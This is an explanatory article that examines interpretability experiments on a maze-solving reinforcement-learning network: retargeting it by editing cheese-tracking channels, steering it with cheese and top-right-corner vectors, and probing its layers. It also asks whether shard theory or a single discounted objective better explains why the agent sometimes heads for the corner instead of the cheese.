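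Averaging over the whole maze also hides important changes. A 25 × 25 maze always has 337 open squares. Suppose resampling shifts 80 percentage points of probability from the cheese's branch to the corner's branch at the decision square and changes nothing elsewhere. The mouse now ends up in a different place, but the average change is only about 0.24 points. One reader of Mini and colleagues' paper made a similar criticism and suggested comparing where the mouse would spend its time in the long run, which would give more weight to the squares that matter. The 11 and 40 per cent figures avoid this problem because they concern only the decision square, but the team gives no random-channel control for them.

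The control also can't rule out that other channels track the cheese. Each of the remaining 117 had only about a 9 per cent chance of being included in a random set of eleven, so the control could easily have missed a few that do.

### Changing one activation

If the mouse relies on channel 55 to locate the cheese, moving the positive values in that channel should change where the mouse goes. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but he didn't record a prediction before trying it. The team chose a place in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55's grid, and set that one activation to +5.5 every time the network ran. They left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged.

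The mouse often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese. Mini and colleagues call this retargeting. It is only approximate because the channel's grid is coarser than the maze.

The value of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. The team tuned it by hand on a single maze and chose a large value because larger values worked better than natural ones. A value this large could push the network into a state that never arises in ordinary mazes, so retargeting alone doesn't establish what channel 55 does in normal operation. Resampling is better evidence of this because it uses only values that the network produced.

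The team also checked whether the channel's negative values matter, since residual addition can carry them past the next ReLU. They set every value in channel 55 to −0.2, except for one large positive value at the target. Retargeting worked about as well as before. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive values there. The channel seems to influence the mouse mainly through its positive values.

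The mouse still navigated the corridors competently after the edit, which was not obvious beforehand. Changing only channel 55 leaves the other ten channels tracking the real cheese, so the network has two conflicting cheese positions. If it had been using the cheese's position to locate the top-right corner, for example, the conflict might have ruined its navigation. This result does not show whether the edit changes the mouse's goal or only where it perceives the cheese.

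### A score for retargeting

To measure how well retargeting works, Mini and colleagues used what they call the normalised path probability. Take the shortest path from the mouse's starting square to a target t steps away, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the network gives to each correct step. The score is their geometric mean:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The product inside the brackets is the probability that the mouse walks to the target without error. Taking the t-th root removes the effect of path length, so a mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whether the path has 3 steps or 30. But its chance of walking the 30-step path without error is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

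The score can be high even when the mouse is almost certain to take a wrong turn. Suppose that a 20-step path includes one junction where the mouse takes the correct branch only 1 per cent of the time, and that it takes each of the other 19 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time. The score is 0.79, although the mouse has less than a 1 per cent chance of walking directly to the target. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2 for every square. The score also does not count recoveries from mistakes, so a mouse that hesitates or steps back may reach the target more often than the product of the step probabilities would indicate.

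The team removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes and tried to send the mouse to each open square in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The mazes come in twelve sizes, so these averages probably cover only about eight mazes.

The walk to the top-right corner of a 13 × 13 maze takes at least 24 steps. Over 24 steps, a score of 0.647 gives about a 1 in 35,000 chance of an error-free walk, and a score of 0.695 gives about 1 in 6,000. The modest difference between the averages could therefore mean a more than fivefold improvement on a long path, though an error-free walk would still be very unlikely. Both averages cover easy and hard targets, and the chances for particular squares vary widely.

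Mini and colleagues show the unmodified network's scores as a coloured map of the maze but don't give an average to compare with 0.647. Squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner already score high on that map. The mouse tends to walk that way anyway, so a good part of the 0.647 isn't due to the edit. Still, the maps show that changing channel 55 raises the scores, and changing all eleven channels raises them further.

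Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still. The team took this as evidence that the network also seeks cheese through mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is probably right, but the comparison may understate the channels' influence. Real cheese produces a natural pattern of activations around its position, while the edit changes only one number in each channel. A cleaner test would replace the eleven channels with their values from the same maze with cheese on the target. If the mouse still did worse than with real cheese, the difference would have to come from outside those channels.

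### Where retargeting fails

Retargeting works best for squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner, and gets worse as the target gets farther from that path. In one version of the edit, which changed seven of the eleven channels, the average score was about 0.9 on the path, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it, and around 0.2 at 50 steps, which is no better than a mouse that moves at random. The edit still raised the score at every distance compared with the unmodified network, because the unmodified mouse hardly ever goes to squares far from the path.

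A reader asked Mini and colleagues how often they could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations worked 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner and about 14 per cent for the bottom-right, but said he hadn't run the statistics. The post also shows the first three mazes the team generated for a demonstration, without selecting for good results, and retargeting failed in one of them.

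When an edit fails, the mouse usually goes to the top right instead. Real cheese in those places also fails to attract the mouse, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the edit gives the rest of the network a poor imitation of cheese.

In a March 2023 post, Turner wrote that the mouse tends to be less retargetable in smaller mazes and that he didn't know why, but the later paper found that the average score falls as mazes get larger. Both can be true. A large maze has more squares far from the path to the corner, which lower the average. In a small maze, most squares have good scores to begin with, so an edit has less room to make a visible difference.

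Later experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models, suggest that whether this kind of edit works depends heavily on the network. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), researchers edited a transformer's internal record of a taxi's position at one layer, then checked whether the transformer's next move suited the new intersection. The edit worked in more than half of the attempts for 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result for the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers replaced activations at one layer with those from a run in which the agent or its goal was somewhere else, and the model's chosen action didn't change in any of 456 runs. The maze network may be unusually easy to redirect because the image enters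 only at the first layer, so later layers can't get the cheese's true position from it again.

### Channels 42 and 55

Turner cited the different effects of editing channels 42 and 55 as an example of separate subshards. Editing channel 55 can attract the mouse to many parts of a maze, and channel 88 behaves similarly. Editing channel 42 seems to have an effect only in certain parts, possibly including the top-right corner.

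Ulisse Mini also found evidence that later layers use the two channels differently, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output. In the comments on Mini and colleagues' work, a member of the team described each channel as a gate to a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions.

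If that is right, the cheese goal is a bundle of related tendencies, as shard theory suggests. But the published evidence is thin. The team illustrated the difference between the channels with examples, and said they didn't know how to steer reliably with channel 42 or when its positive values have a strong effect. Nobody has predicted when each channel should matter and then tested those predictions on new mazes. Channel 42 might simply have a weaker version of the same influence that shows only where the mouse is nearly undecided.

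Mini and colleagues called seven of the eleven channels effective and used them to measure retargeting at different distances, leaving out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99. Yet changing all eleven gave better results than changing only those seven, even though the individual edits to the seven were stronger (+2.3 against +1.0). The four omitted channels probably do something useful in combination with the others.

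### No circuit for the corner

The team never isolated a comparable set of channels for the top-right corner, partly because the corner is harder to look for. An experimenter can move the cheese and see which activations move with it, but the corner is always in the same direction and has no object in it. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later drew on some of the same researchers' ideas, using a game with several objects to collect.

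The closest thing to a way to control the corner goal is a vector that Turner computed across the whole layer by comparing a maze with a version that has an open path to a higher top-right square. Adding this vector attracts the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it has almost no effect. The vector also doesn't identify particular channels that the mouse needs to head for the corner, which one would want from a corner circuit.

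*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looked instead at the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, to find the activations that differed most. In channel 121, the activations summed to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up and to less than 11 when it wasn't.

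The author then placed the mouse on the decision squares of 25 × 25 mazes and kept 1,000 cases in which the cheese was in the historical goal region and channel 121's total was above 30. The path to the cheese led up in 99.5 per cent of these cases, and the mouse nearly always went up. In another 1,000 cases, with the cheese outside that region, the mouse still went up 95 per cent of the time, although the upward path led to the cheese in only 39 per cent of cases and to the corner in the other 61 per cent. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern for moves to the right. The author warned that the contrast may be exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to both destinations when the cheese is in the historical goal region.

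Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward, but it doesn't show that the channel is a corner circuit, because weakening any general tendency to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

These late channels appear to help the network reach both the cheese and the corner. High values in channel 121 go with upward moves whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so if the network has a separate circuit for the corner, it must be earlier or spread across many channels. The author suggested that many components each push for a particular move, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. Turner replied that this was basically shard theory. The author agreed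 that it fit well, but had not thought of shard theory while writing the post. Components that push specifically toward the corner have not been found. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also examined a maze-trained network with a bias toward the top right, and the basic features it identified were walls and pathways.

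## Do the steering vectors change what the agent wants or what it sees?

Before Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels, they changed the mouse's behaviour with a cruder method. They recorded how the presence of cheese altered the activations in a whole layer of the network, then subtracted that change while the mouse ran the maze. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. If the subtraction weakens something like a desire for cheese, the team had found a way to control the cheese shard. If it only hides the cheese, the result is much weaker evidence about the mouse's goals, because any cheese-seeking agent will stop heading for cheese it can't detect.

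### The cheese vector

To get the cheese vector for a maze, the team put the mouse on its starting square and ran the network on two images that were identical except that only one contained cheese. Let A(m, c, a) be the activations at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels when the walls are m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at a. With s for the starting square and ∅ for no cheese, the cheese vector is

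v_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

and the edited activations are

A′ = A(m, c, a) + α · v_cheese

The experimenter sets the coefficient α to −1 to subtract the vector and to +1 to add it. The rest of the network then runs as usual from A′.

Mini and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary layer of two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later stands on a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1).

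The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried on the network. Alex Turner suggested it after reading about a "truth vector" in other research. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already blinded a CoinRun agent to particular objects, but they found their edits by optimisation. Computing the cheese vector takes two runs of the network and a subtraction.

### Where the subtraction is bound to work

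On the starting square, subtracting the vector is certain to make the network ignore the cheese:

A(m, c, s) − [A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)] = A(m, ∅, s)

The right-hand side is what the layer would contain if there were no cheese. In the two-number example, (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). Later layers receive information about the image only through this one, so they must produce the same action probabilities as they would without the cheese.

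Mini and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the maze. They compute the vector once, with the mouse at the start, and subtract the same numbers wherever the mouse goes. To remove the cheese's exact contribution when the mouse is at a, they would have to subtract A(m, c, a) − A(m, ∅, a). The two subtractions agree only if the cheese contributes the same numbers to the layer wherever the mouse is. In the example, the edit produced (−1, −1) on the new square. If the network would also have produced (−1, −1) there without cheese, the edit has hidden the cheese perfectly. If it would have produced (−0.3, −2), the edit has put the network into a state that matches neither the maze with cheese nor the maze without it.

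The network's design gives some reason to expect good agreement. At this layer, an object affects only part of each channel's grid. In a very large maze, the cheese can be so far from both the mouse's starting square and its current square that no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese. The subtraction then removes the cheese exactly. At shorter distances, the affected areas overlap and the network's response to both objects can differ from the sum of its responses to each, so the result is hardest to predict when the mouse is near the cheese.

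One reader of Mini and colleagues noted that subtracting the cheese from the pixels gives a picture without cheese. The reader expected subtraction to keep working at later layers as long as the network was mostly decoding the image, and to stop working where the network had begun to plan its moves. Trying the subtraction at every layer would be informative, but a failure wouldn't necessarily mean that planning had begun. A late layer might combine the positions of the mouse and the cheese, so that a vector computed with the mouse on its starting square no longer works once the mouse has moved.

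### A hundred mazes

The team measured the effect in the 100 mazes that the game generates from seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of a step toward the cheese at decision squares from 0.81 to 0.03.

The probability of a step toward the top-right corner rose substantially. Other actions, such as staying put or turning back, remained about as likely as before, so the edit redirected the mouse without making its behavior erratic. The probability of a step toward the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, seed 16, and by just 0.005.

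Turner later tried the technique on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had deliberately avoided looking at results from them, and recorded an 80 per cent probability that the technique would visibly work on at least 7 of the other 14. It worked on all of them except the 1 × 1 network, which had no cheese-seeking to remove, and the 2 × 2 network, which had too little to judge the effect clearly. The result for the 14 × 14 network was less clean, perhaps because the full vector was too strong. Turner judged success by looking at vector fields, so the other networks have no figure comparable to the fall from 0.81 to 0.03.

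The team worried that any disturbance of this size might make the mouse less drawn to the cheese, so they also tried adding random numbers to the activations, similar in magnitude to the cheese vector's entries. This broke the policy, leaving short arrows that pointed in no consistent direction. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because random numbers disturb the whole layer, including any information about the walls, while a cheese vector must be zero wherever the cheese can't affect the activations.

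In a better control, the team applied the cheese vector from seed 0 to seed 3, a smaller maze, and it had no effect. That vector had a natural size and structure, so its failure shows that subtracting a cheese-like pattern doesn't always make the mouse lose interest in cheese, because the pattern has to suit the maze.

The team first thought of the vector as a kind of general cheese motivation that they could turn up or down. If that were right, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, but Mini and colleagues found that adding it had no effect on the probability of cheese-seeking actions. In many mazes this probability was already high and had little room to rise. But in others the mouse usually passed the cheese by, and stronger motivation should have made a difference there. Other values of α didn't raise the probability appreciably either.

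### Hiding the cheese

Peli Grietzer proposed instead that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the image. Subtracting the vector would then erase the evidence of cheese there, while adding it would supply more evidence of cheese that the network has already detected, which need not change the agent's behavior.

This predicts that a cheese vector will work in another maze if the cheese is in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The cheese is in the same place in seeds 0 and 795, and the vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795. According to Mini and colleagues, a vector often works when the cheese in the new maze is up to two squares away in each direction. Two squares is slightly more than one position on the layer's 16 × 16 grid, so this is about the tolerance we'd expect if the vector removes a signal that the cheese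 produces on the grid.

These transfers are strong evidence against the idea that the vector encodes a general appetite for cheese, which should not depend on where the cheese is. They don't rule out every motivational reading, because a vector that encoded an attraction to one particular spot would also transfer between mazes with cheese at that spot.

The team also compared two vector fields for the same maze, one with no cheese in the image and one with the cheese present but the vector subtracted. If the vector only hides the cheese, the two fields should match. They were practically identical in seeds 0 and 12 but differed in seed 7. Mini and colleagues report such mismatches in a few mazes and say that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

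Seed 7 appears to be a very small maze, in which the mouse is never far from the cheese. A vector computed at the starting square should fit worst in such a maze. The mismatch may therefore result from using one vector for the whole maze, and it's poor evidence that the vector also changes the mouse's motivation.

An easy way to make the comparison more systematic would be to erase the cheese from the image in all 100 mazes and measure the probability of the same step at each decision square. If the median were again about 0.03, hiding the cheese would account for nearly the whole effect. One could also add the cheese vector to a maze with no cheese. If Grietzer is right, the mouse should often head for the empty spot, at least where it would pursue real cheese.

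Even a perfect match between the vector fields couldn't show whether the vector changes perception or motivation, though, because a mouse that detected the cheese but had no interest in it would behave just like a mouse in a cheese-free maze. The way the team constructed the vector favours the hiding explanation, since the vector contains everything that the cheese changes at this layer. If the layer holds both a record of where the cheese is and some measure of its attraction, subtracting the vector removes both at the starting square. To change only the attraction, an experimenter would need to compare two situations in which the network detects the same cheese but pursues it to different degrees.

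### A vector for the corner

One member of the team doubted that such vectors would be useful in language models, arguing that if the idea were so good, they should have more than one vector for the maze. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He had failed to find any others in January 2023, but he now understood the network better. He gave his first new idea a 30 per cent chance of working, and it worked.

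The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the top-right-most square it can reach is closer to the extreme corner of the game grid. Turner took a maze m and opened a path to a higher top-right square, giving a second maze m′. He ran the network on both, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place, and took the difference:

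v_corner = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

The paper by Mini and colleagues describes this top-right vector in two incompatible ways. Its appendix subtracts the original maze from the altered one, as above. The formula in its main text subtracts the altered maze from the original and also removes the cheese from the altered maze:

A(m, c, s) − A(m′, ∅, s)

This must be a misprint. If we subtract and add A(m, ∅, s), the printed formula becomes

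[A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)] − [A(m′, ∅, s) − A(m, ∅, s)]

The first bracket is the cheese vector, and the second is a top-right vector computed without cheese. Adding the printed vector would therefore mean adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector. Each of these edits had practically no effect when the team tried it separately, yet Mini and colleagues report a strong effect from adding their vector. Like the appendix, Turner's original post leaves the cheese unchanged in both mazes and lists the altered maze first.

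Adding the vector often draws the mouse to the top right corner. In seed 0, the mouse normally settles well below the corner, but with the vector it goes all the way there. In a sample of 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to step toward the corner at the decision square. The effect is usually weaker in smaller mazes, and in seed 1 there was none.

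The effect doesn't grow in proportion to the coefficient. In seed 0, Turner found minor changes at 0.5 and a strong attraction to the corner at 1.0. A coefficient of 5 added little, and at 10 the policy was still roughly sensible. At 20 the policy broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to go down or left from every square. The policy's tolerance of a coefficient of 10 puzzled Turner, because adding ten times the vector produces activations that are nothing like those the network produced during training.

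### Why the vectors work in only one direction

Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect on the mouse's behavior, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. If the vector measures how much the mouse is drawn to the top-right corner, subtracting it should make the mouse less likely to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top right, and that the vector raises this priority. That explains why adding the vector works, but not why subtracting it has so little effect.

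The algebra that applied to the cheese applies here too. On the starting square of the maze that supplied the vector,

A(m, c, s) + v_corner = A(m′, c, s)

so adding the vector gives the later layers exactly what they would receive if the path to the top right were really open. The edit may therefore work by making the network respond to a path that isn't there. The original maze has walls in that place, so subtracting the vector removes the signal of a path that the network hadn't detected anyway.

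On this reading, the two vectors fail in opposite directions because the cheese is present and the path is absent. An experimenter can remove evidence of the cheese but gains little by adding more, and the reverse is true for the path. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't rule out a role for priority, because evidence of an open path might raise the network's priority for the corner at a later stage.

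The vector's effects in other mazes fit the idea that it marks a place in the image. The vector from seed 0 worked well in seed 2, but in seed 28 it made the mouse go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. When Turner added a vector from seed 1, a small maze, in the much larger seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the padded game grid, so the top right of a small maze is near the middle of a large one. If the vector had created a general desire to go to the top right, the mouse should have gone to the top right of the large maze.

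Turner wondered why information about wanting the corner wasn't mixed with information about the walls. The failed transfers suggest that it may partly be. Perhaps the vector works in other mazes mainly when they have a suitable corridor in roughly the same part of the image.

### Using both at once

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produces the edit

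A′ = A(m, c, a) − v_cheese + v_corner

In the published example, the mouse ignored the cheese and also went all the way to the top right, when it would normally have stopped short. Mini and colleagues had thought the two vectors might interfere with each other, and they report in their appendix only that the vectors "sometimes" don't. Turner described the effects as roughly additive and thought that combining many such vectors might make it possible to adjust an agent's goals in detail.

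Shard theory would explain the combination by saying that the cheese and the corner influence the decision separately. A simpler explanation is that when the cheese is far from the top right, the two vectors mostly change different positions in the layer's grid, so they have little chance to interfere. The test is also an easy one, because both edits push the mouse toward the top right, where it already tends to go when the cheese is hidden. A harder test would combine the top-right vector with an edit that attracts the mouse somewhere else, and check whether the balance shifts smoothly as one coefficient changes.

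### A belief about the cheese, or a desire for it?

Turner explained his hopes for the technique with an analogy. A researcher records someone's brain activity while they watch television at home and smell a doughnut, and again while they watch television without the smell. If the researcher then adds the difference to the person's brain activity at work, the person might want to eat more doughnuts. But the most immediate difference between the recordings is what the person smells. The edit might simply make them smell a doughnut at work, and the smell might then cause the craving as it normally would. In that case, the edit would change what they want only by changing what they perceive.

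A reader of Mini and colleagues raised the same problem about channel 55, which the team had described as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader suggested that the channel might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, the reader argued, and it also changes the channel, so the belief reading seemed at least as likely.

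Grietzer spoke of motivation mainly because channels such as 42 and 88 appeared to do different things. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to its own conditional pursuit of cheese.

If Grietzer is right, the channels' different roles matter more than the information in any one of them. A single belief about the cheese's location wouldn't need several copies with different effects. But calling a channel a "perceptual gate" concedes part of the objection, because a gate that opens when cheese appears in a certain place is still a detector. The motivation would lie in what happens after the gate opens, and Mini and colleagues say they don't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

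Turner replied more generally that he uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some region of the maze. When cheese is present, that region follows the cheese. By that definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing part of the motivation. He added that motivation must consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivational, so someone who looks at any one of them will be tempted to ask where the motivation really is.

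The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts and that changing a belief about the cheese can redirect the mouse. But in a more intelligent agent with complicated plans, the reader saw no reliable way to produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as "pet all the cats in the environment", by editing beliefs. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent, if any exist, that allow this kind of control. The classic example is a utility function, which scores every outcome, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

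Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give control on that scale. He was more interested in how training builds motivational circuits, and in new ways to steer AI systems. The technique later became a way to steer language models, and its usefulness there doesn't depend on who was right about channel 55.

Turner's definition is so broad that it gives shard theory little support here, though he is surely right that no single activation has to look like a desire. Any agent that finds cheese by looking must have a part that registers the cheese's location and affects where the agent goes. Even a planner with one fixed objective would have such a part, and an experimenter could redirect the planner by editing it. The reader's distinction is more useful for interpreting the edits. By that standard, the experiments with the cheese vector and channel 55 change the target that the rest of the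 network receives, but nobody has shown that they change how it treats a given target.

Shard theory also requires that the situation affect how strongly the mouse pursues cheese the network has already detected. Evidence for this has to come from comparing what the network detects with what the mouse does.

### Cheese that the network registers and the mouse ignores

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), an AI safety course project on the same network, attempted that comparison. Its author expected the cheese to influence the mouse only when the two were close. To test this, the author removed all the inner walls from a 15 × 15 maze, so that the mouse could go in any direction from almost anywhere, and moved the cheese around.

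With no cheese in this empty maze, the mouse clearly preferred the upper right only near the edges and corners. In the middle, its arrows pointed in no consistent direction, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule of always going to the top-right corner. When cheese was in the top-right corner, the arrows in much of the maze turned decisively toward it. Cheese in the other corners or near the centre changed nearby arrows but barely affected distant ones.

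The author then trained probes to predict whether the maze contained cheese. Probes are small statistical models that predict a fact about the input from a network's activations. The training data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions in the empty maze, with cheese in half of the examples, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The author predicted that probes would succeed in the early layers and fail in the later ones whenever the mouse was outside the cheese's area of influence. A sudden drop in accuracy might mark the layer that determines whether the mouse pursues the cheese. No such drop appeared, and the probes were perfectly accurate in most layers and still 90 per cent accurate at the policy output.

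A probe needed more than 100 activations after the first residual block, more than 50 after the second, and only one after the third, where Mini and colleagues applied their vectors.

The size of the maze probably explains that last result, which might otherwise suggest that the network has one cheese detector for the whole maze. An activation in the middle of this layer depends on a patch of the image roughly 16 maze squares wide, and a 15 × 15 maze, which sits in the middle of the image, just fits inside that patch. In a 25 × 25 maze, no activation at this layer could respond to cheese in every position.

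The probe's 90 per cent result at the policy output shows that the cheese nearly always leaves some trace there, even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changes when the cheese is far away. This is possible because a probe can pick up differences much too small to affect the mouse. Mini and colleagues also explain that the output has 15 numbers, more than the game has actions, with three standing for left, three for right and seven for staying put. Some of the trace could therefore lie in how the network divides probability among duplicates of the same action, which makes no difference to what the mouse does.

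### How the distance to the cheese enters

The study's next measurement has a direct bearing on the cheese vector. The author fixed the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse along the diagonal, from the square next to the cheese to the opposite corner. At each step, the author compared the activations with and without cheese, using

d = ‖A(m, c, a) − A(m, ∅, a)‖ / √N

where N is the number of activations in the layer and the double bars stand for the length of the vector between them. This is the size of a cheese vector recomputed for each position of the mouse, and dividing by √N makes layers of different sizes comparable.

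In the early layers, d barely changed as the mouse moved. It began to depend on the mouse's distance only after the first residual block of the third large block, which comes after the layer where Mini and colleagues subtracted their vector. At that layer, the cheese seems to contribute about the same amount wherever the mouse is, which helps explain why a cheese vector from the starting square works across the maze. The match need not be exact, because two vectors of equal length can still point in different directions.

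In the later layers, the cheese had a much larger effect when the mouse was close to it. The effect was greatest in the fully connected layer and had mostly faded when the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal. This distance roughly matches the size of the area of influence in the vector fields. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* concludes that this layer is probably the main place where the network encodes the value of being near cheese. But the layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so part of its sensitivity to cheese may serve to predict reward rather than choose a move.

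Probes for the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese gave similar results. Probes on early layers predicted it poorly. At the layer where Mini and colleagues applied their vectors, a probe using 10,000 activations accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in distance. Probes after the first residual block of the third large block did better however many activations they used, and even a single activation was fairly informative. Accuracy then fell at the policy output.

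### Does context act after perception?

These results fit an account in which the network first detects the cheese and later factors in its distance, so that nearby cheese has more influence on the next move. That is close to what shard theory means by a goal that depends on context. But the probes can't establish this account, because they show only that the presence and distance of the cheese can be recovered from the activations, not that the network uses either to make decisions. The author acknowledges that the study found correlations and didn't test for causation.

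Testing in empty mazes is another weakness, since the network never trained on anything like them. Its odd behaviour in the middle of an empty maze may reflect confusion about the missing walls. In ordinary mazes, the mouse often turns toward the cheese at a distant decision square, so cheese can certainly attract it from much farther than four squares away. The area of influence that the study measured may therefore apply only to empty mazes.

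The earlier interventions provide some of the causal evidence that the probes lack. In the resampling experiment, the mouse usually ignored the bottom-right corner even when the eleven channels contained a normal record of cheese there, so the later layers must have been at least partly responsible for disregarding it. The other 117 channels contained no sign of cheese there, which may have weakened the effect of the resampling.

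But the second half of the network has to work out which step leads toward the cheese as well as weigh up goals, and this may be harder when the route is long. The mouse could ignore distant cheese because the network fails to connect it to the next move, rather than because distance weakens the mouse's desire for it. The mouse also ignored distant cheese in empty mazes, which have no corridors to trace. This is some evidence against the first explanation, but empty mazes are very unlike those in training.

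*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* proposes the most direct test of this idea, which is to isolate whatever represents the distance between mouse and cheese in the third large block, then edit it and see how the mouse responds. Suppose the edit made the network represent distant cheese as close without altering its record of where the cheese was. If the mouse then headed for the real cheese along the correct corridors, the edit would have changed how strongly it pursued cheese that the network had already located.

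## Could a single fixed objective explain the same behaviour?

An agent with a single goal can pursue nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. If cheese is worth less to the mouse when the walk is longer, one fixed objective could send it to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The maze network's behaviour supports shard theory only if context-dependent goals fit it better than objectives of this kind do.

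### Two values and a discount

The simplest candidate gives the cheese a fixed value V_c and the top-right corner a fixed value V_k, and discounts each by the path distance to it. If these distances are d_c and d_k from the decision square, the agent heads for the cheese when

γ^(d_c) × V_c > γ^(d_k) × V_k

Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on the difference between the two walks:

d_c − d_k < ln(V_c / V_k) / ln(1 / γ)

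Nothing else about the maze affects the choice. Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 9.9, and γ is 0.999, as in training. The right-hand side is then about 10, so the agent takes the cheese unless the walk to it is more than 10 steps longer than the walk to the corner.

Two mazes could both have the cheese 12 steps from the decision square and the corner 30 steps away, even if the cheese is just behind a wall, two squares from the decision square, in one maze and at the end of a straight corridor in the other. In both mazes, the cheese would be worth 10 × 0.999^12 ≈ 9.88 and the corner 9.9 × 0.999^30 ≈ 9.61, so the agent would have to choose the cheese. Making its choices partly random wouldn't make it behave differently in the two mazes, because the probabilities would still depend on the same two numbers.

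The two values also have to be close at this discount rate, because being 10 steps closer to a reward makes up for a difference in value of only 1 per cent. The largest mazes have 337 open squares, so no walk is longer than 336 steps, and a reward 336 steps away keeps 71 per cent of its value. If the corner were worth less than 71 per cent as much as the cheese, the agent would go to the cheese every time. A single objective of this form must therefore make an empty corner nearly as valuable as the cheese, or discount much more steeply than the training did.

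This model fits one of the two well-supported effects in the regressions, that a longer path to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there. It also fits a result that Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner set aside, that the mouse went to the cheese more often when the walk to the corner was longer, after controlling for the other distances.

A simple model with a single fixed objective fails to explain the largest effect, that of the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner. Leaving this distance out lowered the regression's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and Mini and colleagues report mostly consistent findings across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions. The distance's coefficient is negative, but the simple model should, if anything, produce a positive one. For a given walk to the cheese, cheese farther from the corner usually means a longer walk to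 the corner, which should make the cheese more attractive by comparison.

The model also doesn't account for the effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. This matters less, because the effect was 0.7 points and disappeared in a second batch of runs. The model can't explain why the mouse sometimes settles somewhere other than the cheese or the corner, though nobody has published a count of how often this happens.

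### A better single objective

Grietzer and Turner argued that the straight-line effects seem to rule out simple discounting, but they also proposed a cleverer objective that might survive. It has four parts:

- On every turn, the agent receives some value for being near the top-right corner, and more the closer it is.
- Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant amount.
- The agent doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.
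- The agent discounts later value.

They gave no formula, but it's easy to supply one. Let the value of each turn be 1 / (1 + D), where D is the straight-line distance to the corner, and let b be the bonus for being on the cheese's square. An agent that settles on the cheese expects b + 1 / (1 + D) on every turn from then on, while one that settles in the corner expects 1. Ignoring the small amounts it collects on the way, it prefers the cheese when

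γ^(d_c) × (b + 1 / (1 + D)) > γ^(d_k)

With b = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and a walk of 20 steps to the corner, three mazes come out as follows:

| Cheese to corner, straight line | Walk to cheese | Value of cheese ÷ value of corner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 squares | 20 steps | 1.04 | Cheese |
| 20 squares | 20 steps | 0.95 | Corner |
| 6 squares | 40 steps | 0.85 | Corner |

This objective reproduces both of the well-supported effects. Cheese far from the corner is less attractive because sitting on it gives up most of the value of being near the corner, and cheese at the end of a long path is less attractive because of the delay. But the second effect needs a steeper discount than the one used in training, because at γ = 0.999 the 40-step walk would not change the choice.

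The objective might even explain some of the mazes in which the mouse stops short. A dead end three squares from the corner is worth a quarter as much per turn as the corner. If the corridors make the corner a 75-step walk and γ is 0.97, discounting cuts the corner's value to about 10 per cent, so the agent does better to stay at the dead end. The objective still doesn't explain why the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese would matter, but that effect may not exist.

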